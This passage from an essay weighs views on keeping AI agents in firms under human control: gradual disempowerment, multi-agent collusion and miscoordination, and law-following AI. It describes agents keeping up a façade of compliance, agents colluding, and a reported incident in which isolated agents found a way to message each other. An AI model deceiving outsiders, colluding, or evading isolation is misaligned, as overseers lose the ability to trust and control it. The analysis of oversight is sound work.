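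The calculation doesn't apply to literal compliance, because even a perfect log of the refunds would contain no sign of anything hidden. To detect it, someone would have to count the broken chairs.

### Four positions on human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They think people's work will increasingly consist of directing and monitoring AI. Firms can also limit an agent's access, audit it and build in automatic shut-offs, none of which requires the agent to have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, but they also want policy to give firms stronger reasons to keep control.

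Luna's shop fits this picture so far. But a façade may serve the firm's interests. An owner will quickly stop an agent that orders 120 eggs for a café without a stove, but has much less reason to stop one that writes excellent reports about a policy nobody follows, since investors have rewarded companies for announcing plans they never used. Commercial pressure favours agents that serve the owner, whether or not they are honest with outsiders.

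Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A firm that depends on workers has to keep them willing to work, and a government that depends on taxpayers has to keep them productive. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do formal controls such as voting and consumer choice. This can happen without any agent deceiving anyone or seizing power. A firm that replaces its staff with AI is a small example, because employees can expose their employer only while the firm needs them there for other reasons.

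People would still own AI-run firms and could use their own AI to watch them. A shareholder who can't read a million log entries could have an agent read them, which a Wells Fargo shareholder couldn't do in 2010. If agents do roughly what their users want, it isn't obvious why owners would let their firms stop serving their interests. This argument is convincing for owners and for customers who can leave, but it does little for people who live downstream of a factory and neither own shares in it nor buy from it, since their main protection may have been an employee with a conscience.

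*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures that can arise when many agents interact into conflict, unwanted collusion and miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to act together. Testing agents one at a time can miss all three. The furniture shop's drift is a case of miscoordination, since both agents would pass an individual honesty test. Collusion would be harder to detect, because many checks on a firm involve asking someone else whether its records are true.

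Much of Hammond and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, and a catalogue of possible failures doesn't show how often they will happen. Firms can also make collusion harder by using different models and restricting which agents can message each other. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, which is the kind of failure Hammond and colleagues had warned about. But METR could later use those messages to reconstruct what the agents had done, and few human conspiracies leave so much evidence.

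*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders, and giving them legal duties without the rights of a person. The aim is to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that loyally break the law for whoever instructs them. Law-following agents would partly replace the employee who refuses to enter false figures. They might even do better, because they don't depend on a salary and copies of the same agent would refuse at every firm that uses it.

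It would not address most gaps between policy and practice in lawful organizations, since it is usually legal for an organization to ignore its own flexible-working policy. It can also be unclear what obeying the law requires. Edelman and colleagues found that US judges came to treat the mere presence of a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. An agent that learned the law from those judgments could set up the procedure, file the paperwork and conclude, with some legal support, that it had complied.
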